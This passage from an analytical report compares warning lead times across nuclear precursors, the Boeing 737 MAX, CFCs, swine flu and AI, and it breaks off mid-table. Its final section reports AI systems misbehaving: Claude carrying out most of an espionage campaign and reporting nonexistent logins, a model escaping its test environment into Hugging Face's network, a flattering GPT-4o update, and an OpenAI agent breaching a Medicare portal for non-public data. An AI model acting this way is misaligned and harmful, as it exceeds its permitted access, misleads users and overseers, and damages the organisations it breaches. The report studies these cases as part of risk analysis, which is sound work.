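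Analysts also score faults that happened to do no harm. Suppose the outside supply never failed, but one generator had been broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, before anyone noticed. If the plant loses outside power three times a century on average, the chance of losing it in those 73 days was about 0.006. The chance of core damage was 0.006 × 0.02 × 0.05, or six in a million, compared with about 0.1 in a million if both generators had worked. The score is the increase, just under six in a million.

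The NRC calls a fault of this kind a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage, and a significant precursor if it adds at least one in 1,000. The threshold can be higher for an incident such as a sudden shutdown, which must also score higher than the loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat would. In July 2024, a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 scored four in a million and counted as a precursor. A transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, had scored six in a million that March but did not count, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

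### What the programme finds and what it misses

Plants filed 165 incident reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts set aside 141 at the first screening and studied the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported. Most of the ten involved emergency diesel generators. Failures of these generators produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record. One precursor, with a preliminary score of three in a million, was a pressurizer relief valve at South Texas 1 that, for a year, would not have worked properly.

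The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the combined risk, so the number of precursors in a year is a poor measure of danger. The latest incident on the NRC's list of significant precursors is the severe damage to the reactor vessel lid discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002. No event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence," which the NRC must report to Congress, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

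The programme covers only American plants, so the incident at Beznau would still fall outside it. Plants usually don't have to report the failure of one component if a backup remains, and analysts search back at most a year for overlapping faults. Most of the plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately.

A score also depends on the model behind it. In 1977 the manuals and the simulator were wrong about what a leak at the top of the pressurizer would do, and a risk model built on the same belief could have scored the Davis-Besse incident too low. The NRC's analysts now compare each incident with the model and change the model if they don't match. That would help with a surprise like Davis-Besse, but only if someone noticed the gauge had behaved strangely and put it in the report.

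Even an accurate score measures only how close one plant came to an accident. The September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse scored one in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant. That understates its importance, because operators at every other Babcock & Wilcox plant had learned the same wrong response, and a calculation for Davis-Besse alone would have left out the risk at those plants.

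## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent pilots an emergency instruction within nine days and had a numerical estimate of the remaining risk within five weeks, whereas the warning from Davis-Besse never led to a decision. A second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, still crashed on 10 March 2019, before the permanent repair was ready, killing 157 people. Here the available signal is the first crash and harm onset is the second, so L is 132 days.

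### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its nose more likely to rise at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

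On each flight, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Slides from a Boeing safety meeting on 15 November 2018, which the U.S. House of Representatives published in a hearing record, describe what happened if that sensor wrongly read high. MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released it. If they did not fully undo each movement, the tail could eventually push the nose down harder than they could pull it up. Two cutout switches would stop the movements, but before the first crash Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

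### The 132 days

| Event | Date | Days after the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash | 29 October 2018 | 0 |
| FAA's emergency directive | 7 November 2018 | 9 |
| FAA engineers' risk analysis | 3 December 2018 | 35 |
| FAA review board considers the analysis | 11 December 2018 | 43 |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash | 10 March 2019 | 132 |
| FAA grounds the MAX | 13 March 2019 | 135 |
| Software fix, as the FAA expected in December | July 2019 | 245 to 275 |
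| FAA completes recertification | 18 November 2020 | 751 |

The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) gave airlines three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. It listed nine possible symptoms of a bad sensor reading and told crews to use the cutout switches if the stabilizer moved on its own. It did not name MCAS. The FAA called the directive an interim action. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, wrote that the FAA had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive.

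D for the software fix was therefore only nine days. If Boeing had delivered the fix at the end of July 2019, R would have been 266 days:

M = 132 − 9 − 266 = −143 days

Boeing sounded more optimistic when it met the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November. One of its officials said the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". A fix on that schedule would have arrived in early January, two months before the second crash.

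### The risk analysis of December 2018

FAA engineers use a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology to estimate the danger from a known fault. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how they applied it to MCAS. The engineers assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years, that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS moved the stabilizer wrongly, and that a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. They estimated that there would be about 15 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life.

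Accounts of the analysis differ on the fleet's life and on what the estimate assumed. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the exact figure as 15.4 accidents and puts the fleet's life at about 45 years. It says the estimate assumed no improvements after the Lion Air crash. According to the House committee, the estimate allowed for the emergency directive and left out only the software fix.

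### What the estimate implied before July 2019

The committee worked out that 15 accidents in 30 years meant one every two years. That applies to a full fleet of 4,800, and in the winter of 2018–19 fewer than a tenth of those aircraft were flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the crashes, which brought the fleet from about 240 to 387. At that pace it would have passed 500 by July. A reasonable average for the eight months from early December to the end of July is 400 aircraft. If every aircraft carries the same risk each year, the FAA's figures give

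15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) = 0.000107 accidents per aircraft per year

400 × (8 ÷ 12) × 0.000107 = 0.029 accidents

So the chance of another crash before the fix was about 3 percent, or about 2 percent if the fleet's life was 45 years. An official who trusted the analysis had some reason to think the aircraft could keep flying until July.

That conclusion depended heavily on the assumed share of crews who would mishandle a sensor failure. If the engineers multiplied that share by the rate of sensor failures, their figures imply about 1,540 failures over the fleet's life, or roughly one for every 94 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, about three failures would occur before the end of July. The table keeps the failure rate the same and changes only the assumption about crews.

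| Crews who fail to react properly | Accidents over the fleet's life | Expected accidents before the fix | Chance of at least one before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 | 76% |

The fleet's record allowed a cruder check of the FAA's figure. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash. If deliveries were steady, that was about 170 aircraft-years of flying, with one crash. At the same rate, 400 aircraft would have had 1.6 crashes by the end of July. One accident is a weak basis for a rate, and regulators only make this calculation after a crash, which biases the result upwards. Pilots also knew more after the directive than the Lion Air crew had. But the FAA's figure was about 55 times lower, and it needed better support than an untested assumption about how pilots behave.

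### Grounding, instruction or software

| Option | Time to take effect | Cost | In place by 10 March 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground the fleet | Hours | About $1 billion a month to Boeing, plus losses to airlines | Yes, if ordered |
| Instruct pilots | 12 days after the crash | Small | Yes, but it did not prevent the second crash |
| Wait for new software | Expected July 2019 | Engineering work, with flights continuing | No |

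2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that the 20-month grounding after the Ethiopian crash cost Boeing more than $20 billion. If the FAA had grounded the aircraft when its review board met on 11 December, the order would have taken effect 89 days before that crash.

On the FAA's assumptions, an eight-month grounding would have cost Boeing some $8 billion and averted about five expected deaths, or $1.5 billion for each. If half of all crews would have mishandled a failure, the same grounding would have averted about 270 expected deaths, at roughly $30 million each. These estimates leave out the airlines' losses, and nobody in December 2018 knew how long the repair would take. A regulator who believed the FAA's assumptions would have kept the aircraft flying, while one who took the higher error rate seriously would have had a strong case for grounding it.

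Other measures would have gone further than a directive but been less drastic than a grounding. If Boeing had paused deliveries after the Lion Air crash, the MAX would have flown about a quarter less before the second crash on 10 March. Simulator training might have helped more, but on 30 January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read written material about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA, which had some doubts, agreed to evaluate the proposal and scheduled simulator tests for 13 March.

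### The FAA's reasons and its critics

The FAA let the MAX keep flying mainly because it regarded pilots as part of the safety system. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that "we rely on the pilots to do certain things". The review board's form described the fleet's risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until the new software arrived. According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, an FAA spokesman said that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach.

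Dickson gave a different reason at a hearing in December 2019, when he said the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in later written answers, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. Although the full investigation took a year, the directive of 7 November had already described the mechanism.

More seriously, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew's response. A bad sensor reading could make the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude while the nose was dropping. The FAA had little data of its own to correct Boeing's assessment. According to HSToday's summary of a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency lacked measurements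 of how pilots react in abnormal situations.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that analysts using the method sometimes varied one input at a time but did not work out the full range of uncertainty in the result before comparing it with the FAA's risk limits. If the December 2018 analysis had shown a range from 3 to 76 percent, the review board would have faced a much harder decision. The FAA declined to discuss that analysis with the expert panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

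The House committee goes further and accuses the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. That is too strong if it means that officials ignored a high estimate of the risk, since their own figures indicated a low risk over those months. It is easier to fault them for accepting the assumption about pilots without testing it. The inspector general's review found that the FAA's response had broadly followed its usual process.

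After the second crash the FAA again waited for data. By 12 March China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA said that evening that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flight paths matched and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that meant MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet at three o'clock that afternoon.

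Reporters drew opposite conclusions from the inspector general's account of those three days. Flying magazine wrote that senior officials had overruled engineers who wanted a grounding, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* said the officials had waited for better data and had not overridden anyone. No third aircraft crashed in the meantime. But the FAA had not documented beforehand how it would decide on a grounding. Triggers for AI restrictions are meant to avoid this problem by setting the conditions for action in advance.

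### Signals before the first crash

The best early measurement came from a Boeing flight simulator in late 2012. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds for a pilot to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer. A Boeing engineer described the result in an email to two test pilots on 1 November 2012, almost six years before the Lion Air crash. The eventual redesign took about two years, so if Boeing had started then, it could have finished roughly four years before the crash.

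Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of it only in 2020. The test shows that the danger was measurable and that someone at Boeing recognised it well before the crashes. However, one slow reaction is not enough to estimate how often airline crews would fail, and Boeing changed MCAS after the test.

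The later changes to MCAS should have prompted new tests. JATR (2019), an international review of the certification, describes how MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had completed its analysis of single and multiple failures before redesigning MCAS during flight testing, and had not repeated the analysis afterward. Boeing had also judged that repeated wrong activations were no worse than a single one. These gaps were visible in Boeing's files, but the files could not have shown how large the risk was because the necessary measurements had not been made.

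Another fault, easier to check, was that most MAX aircraft failed to give pilots the intended alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The FAA learned of this only after the Lion Air crash.

### Certification after the crashes

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which replaced the emergency directive, required new display software, revised crew procedures, changes to the stabilizer's wiring, a sensor test and a check flight for each MAX, in addition to new MCAS software. The FAA normally lets Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf, but it made the compliance decisions for these design changes itself.

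In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight and add safety reporting requirements. The law also commissioned the National Academies' study of the risk method. The FAA accepted all seven recommendations that the inspector general made in 2023, including documenting how the agency decides whether to ground a fleet and updating the handbook for its risk analyses.

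Supervision of Boeing's factories remained weak. In 2024, after grounding the 737-9 version of the MAX, the FAA said it would re-examine how much authority it delegates to the company. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the agency's oversight of production ineffective and found that it had no criteria for returning delegated authority.

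The inspector general has also criticised pilots' knowledge of another hazard on the MAX, an engine device that can lead to smoke in the cockpit. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, training simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke. The inspector general urged the FAA to tell pilots about the risk and make sure airlines train them for it until the fleet has a permanent repair.

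## Early action on ozone in the 1970s and swine flu in 1976

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying because of a low and poorly tested estimate of the risk. In the 1970s, by contrast, the US government twice acted before the harm it feared had appeared. It banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons after a chemical theory, which proved correct, predicted that these compounds would damage the ozone layer. It also set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

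### A prediction from chemistry

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they do not burn or poison people and react with few other substances. By the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air far from any factory. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory of what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere.

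Because CFCs are so stable, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ozone there, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At that height, ultraviolet light also splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and each of these atoms attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone into ordinary oxygen, and the second frees the chlorine atom to react with more ozone. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

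The indicator was the amount of CFCs in the air, and the theory explained why it mattered. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of dated warnings, also places the signal in 1974, though it notes that people may have missed earlier clues. Waiting for a measured loss of ozone was risky because the main CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years, so damage would continue for decades after production stopped.

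### The aerosol ban

The American ban on CFCs in most spray cans took effect at the end of 1978, four and a half years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Spray cans were an easy place to start because they accounted for about half of American CFC use, and pump sprays and other propellants were cheap and already on sale.

The bans did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and world CFC production began to rise again in the early 1980s. Even so, production of the two main CFCs was about the same in 1987 as in 1974. It had been growing by roughly 10 percent a year before the warning, and 13 more years at that pace would have multiplied it by about 3.5 (1.1¹³). The bans were not the only reason for the difference, since economic growth had slowed and many shoppers had given up spray cans before the law required it.

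Further restrictions stalled, partly because the predicted harm kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, but its 1984 estimate was 2 to 4 percent. A government that followed the latest estimate would have had the least reason to act just before the damage became known.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The theory had predicted a gradual loss of a few percent worldwide, greatest at a height of about 40 kilometres. The Antarctic loss was far larger, came suddenly each spring and occurred at less than half that height.

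Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but the models of the time included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form. Fairly harmless chlorine compounds turn into other forms on the surface of the cloud particles, and sunlight breaks these apart when it returns in spring. The freed chlorine then destroys most of the ozone at that height within weeks.

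If harm onset is 1980, the year scientists use as their benchmark for recovery, the lead time was about six years. The aerosol ban took effect within that time, but the worldwide response did not. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. To the nearest year,

M = 6 − 13 − 1 = −8 years

The earlier work still made the final response much faster. Only 28 months passed between the report of the ozone hole and the signing of the Protocol. The United Nations Environment Programme had been bringing scientists and officials together since the 1970s. In March 1985, two months before the report, governments had signed a framework treaty that required no cuts but committed them to cooperate. American companies already faced restrictions at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont, the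 largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

The Protocol began with a freeze on CFCs, followed by a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s, and let governments tighten the limits as the science improved. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The decisive aircraft measurements became public two weeks later, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

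Countries have cut ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent from 1990 levels. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### Swine flu at Fort Dix

About 19,000 people were at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, in January 1976, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006). Many of them caught respiratory infections that month. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary, describes what followed. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine influenza in four recruits, one of whom had died. Later tests confirmed nine more cases and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus.

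The 1976 swine flu virus had passed from person to person, which swine influenza rarely did. It was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had antibodies against it. Many experts also believed that changes of this kind in the flu virus came about once a decade and that a pandemic followed each one. But investigators found no other human outbreaks.

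In 1976 there seemed, for once, to be time to vaccinate people before the next winter. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes earlier American planning as mainly a reaction to new viruses. In the 1957 pandemic, health workers gave only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before the major outbreaks began.

When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these numbers. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* adds that nobody at the meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the 1918 virus.

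The warning became more alarming as it moved up the government. Within three days the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". On 24 March, 41 days after the CDC identified the virus, President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

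### Forty million injections

The first injections came on 1 October, 191 days after Ford's decision, so the programme would have protected nobody if the virus had returned in September. Trials had not established the right dose for children, and the vaccine makers could not get insurance until Congress made the federal government responsible for claims.

On 11 October three people over 70 died soon after receiving injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on an ordinary day, so some would inevitably die just after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have explained this to the public beforehand.

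The vaccine's real side effect emerged in the third week of November, when a doctor in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes paralysis. The CDC took little interest in a single case, but more reports soon came from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. On 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the programme. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season.

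According to *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a recent review, doctors reported 1,098 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, and 532 of the patients had recently had the swine flu vaccine. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

The suspension also limited protection against the Victoria flu strain, which was still circulating. Manufacturers had mixed vaccine against it with some of the swine flu vaccine, so the CDC had withheld both. After a Victoria outbreak in a Miami nursing home, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the mixed vaccine in February 1977.

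Swine flu did not return that winter in the United States or anywhere else, so the warning was a false alarm for that season.

### Separate triggers for preparing and injecting

Sencer's memo gave the government about two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg point out that this deadline applied only to making the vaccine. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March, planned its distribution, and decided later whether to start injections. They suggest a second outbreak of a stated size as the trigger for injections.

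Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, had asked on 10 March at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, so officials had no agreed way to use the evidence that came in later. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Tests on monkeys also suggested a mild disease, but officials did not change the plan after either result.

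Sencer's staff had considered a stockpile and rejected it because influenza spreads quickly. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, but an infected person falls ill within days, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. They also worried that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would blame the officials who had left it there.

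The objection about speed is serious. Some sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of the virus reappearing. Reaching 200 million people in that time would have required about 23 million injections a week, but the programme's reported peak was 6.4 million. Fear of a visible epidemic would have brought more people to the clinics, but many would probably have caught the virus before they were vaccinated.

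A stockpile would still have removed most of the 191 days between the decision and the first injection. Officials could also have waited to decide until October, after eight months without anyone finding the virus spreading, instead of deciding in March on a few weeks of evidence. In an uncertain case like this one, the extra evidence seems worth some loss of speed, provided that clinics have rehearsed and officials have agreed on the trigger in advance.

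### Was the decision reasonable at the time?

Decades later, Edwin Kilbourne, an influenza specialist who advised Ford, still maintained in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that immediate vaccination was based on the science available in an unprecedented situation. Sencer and Millar (2006) argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that protection against influenza would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome if the virus had spread.

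A rough calculation supports them. The pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans, or 165 per million. A vaccine that prevented 70 percent of such deaths would save about 115 lives per million people vaccinated. The CDC's first 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome included six deaths. At that rate, one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations means about 0.6 deaths per million. The injections would therefore save more lives than they cost if the chance of such a pandemic was above

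0.6 ÷ 115 ≈ 0.5 percent

Even the lowest of the advisers' usual estimates, 2 percent, was four times as high. The calculation omits survivors left with paralysis, a risk the advisers did not know about in March. More importantly, it compares vaccinating people with never vaccinating them, whereas Neustadt and Fineberg wanted to wait for a clearer sign. By December, after ten months without a second outbreak, the chance may well have fallen below half a percent.

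### How many false alarms were there?

The 1976 swine flu programme is one of the few clear false alarms in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases in which regulators had supposedly acted against a danger that did not exist. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken mandatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. The 88 cases break down as follows:

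| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

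The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 in case of losses to a crop disease, which did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings, and that fear of them should not prevent precaution.

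Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected that an earlier version of the count classified highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

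The figure of four in 88 is too low to use as a general rate of false alarms. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out harmless, the total would rise to 36, or 41 percent. If only the real risks and the confirmed false alarms count, the share is four in 32, or 12.5 percent. The 11 alarms without regulation also matter when studying warnings, since some British parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine although no regulator had restricted it. Critics chose the 88 cases to complain about, so the cases are not a representative sample of precautions. The study still shows that many well-known examples of overreaction are weak.

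### Counting harm that did not happen

The swine flu programme cost federal, state and local agencies about $124 million. Settlements and legal costs from more than 4,100 lawsuits added roughly $100 million. The total is about 6 percent of the estimated economic cost of the 1968 pandemic, before adjusting for inflation. Some of the money had lasting value, because the programme created a national disease-tracking system, which helped to identify the side effect.

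A mistaken aerosol ban would have done less harm than a mistaken vaccination campaign. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, companies could have gone back to CFCs, and consumers would have lost little in the meantime. Storing unused vaccine would also have cost mainly money. But nobody can reverse an injection, so starting vaccinations needed stronger evidence than manufacturing the vaccine.

The benefits of early action are harder to measure because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. It is fairly clear that the American vaccinations did not prevent a swine flu epidemic, because the virus also failed to spread in countries without a mass vaccination programme. For ozone, there is no real-world comparison, so researchers have to rely on models. In a simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009, production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year without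 regulation, and about two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065.

Successful precautions are easy to mistake for unnecessary ones. Ozone depletion is on the list of 88 because a book published in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, dismissed it as a false alarm. Nobody can identify the people who would have developed skin cancer if governments had not restricted CFCs, whereas each lawsuit over the swine flu vaccine had a named plaintiff.

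## Warnings and harms from AI so far

The swine flu warning of 1976 could be checked within one winter, but warnings about AI rarely have such a clear deadline. For cyberattacks, researchers now have enough measured signals and documented harms to estimate how long the warning came before the harm. In biology, developers reported a worrying signal in 2025, and nobody has publicly attributed a biological attack to AI since. Other harms came from behaviour that developers had not tested for before release.

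### Hacking ability and the first attacks run by AI

The indicator is the share of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.

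Developers run similar tests and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* that it saw early warning signs of rapid progress in abilities that could be misused. Claude had improved from high-school to undergraduate level in hacking exercises within a year.

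The onset of harm in this case is the first documented campaign of intrusions carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not exist, or described information as secret when it was already public.

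Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations over the next ten days. Other defenders could not read about the campaign until 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. The intrusions must have started somewhat before mid-September. An earlier campaign using another company's model may also have gone unnoticed, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. The lead times below could therefore be too long.

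More warning signs and attacks followed in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts how, in July, an AI model escaped its test environment and got into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* attributes the breach to OpenAI. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a large business in cyber defence, adds that suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. A run of critical software flaws followed in October, including some in PHP. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes that month as when AI's cyber risks began to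 materialise.

| Starting signal | Time to the espionage campaign (mid-September 2025) | Time to the firewall attacks (23 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024: models complete about a tenth of AISI's apprentice-level tasks | About a year and a half | More than two and a half years |
| March 2025: Anthropic's published warning | Six months | 19 months |
| April 2026: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | None, because the harm came first | Six months |

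The last column uses a looser criterion for harm. The attackers who broke into firewalls through the PHP flaws used AI tools, but nobody has shown that AI did most of the work.

The signal from early 2024 gives the longest lead time but the weakest reason to act. A model that failed nine in ten apprentice-level tasks posed little threat, so only someone who expected rapid improvement would have prepared. AISI also did not publish its first analysis of the trend until December 2025, after the espionage campaign. Anthropic publicly named the danger in March 2025, so six months is the better estimate of the warning before the first attack. That is long enough to install patches, but not to replace old equipment such as the scanners that left English hospitals exposed in 2017.

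One test gave no warning of the espionage campaign. At the end of 2025, after the campaign had happened, every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A likely explanation is that the attackers had people to choose targets and make the main decisions, whereas a model has to complete the test alone. A government that waited for the first success on this test would have begun to act in early 2026, months after the harm.

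### Harms that testers were not looking for

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had run automated tests of ability, safety tests for serious harms and a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff had also tried the model before release, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favourable results than to its staff's unease.

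Users' reactions made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April, about two days after the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. That took about a day, so the repair was complete about four days after the release. OpenAI could respond this quickly because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers.

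A test for sycophancy could have existed much earlier. In October 2023, 18 months before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that all five AI assistants they studied were sycophantic. OpenAI promised to add such tests to its release process only after it had withdrawn the new version.

Recognition took far longer in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own) breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from another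 Australian institution, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
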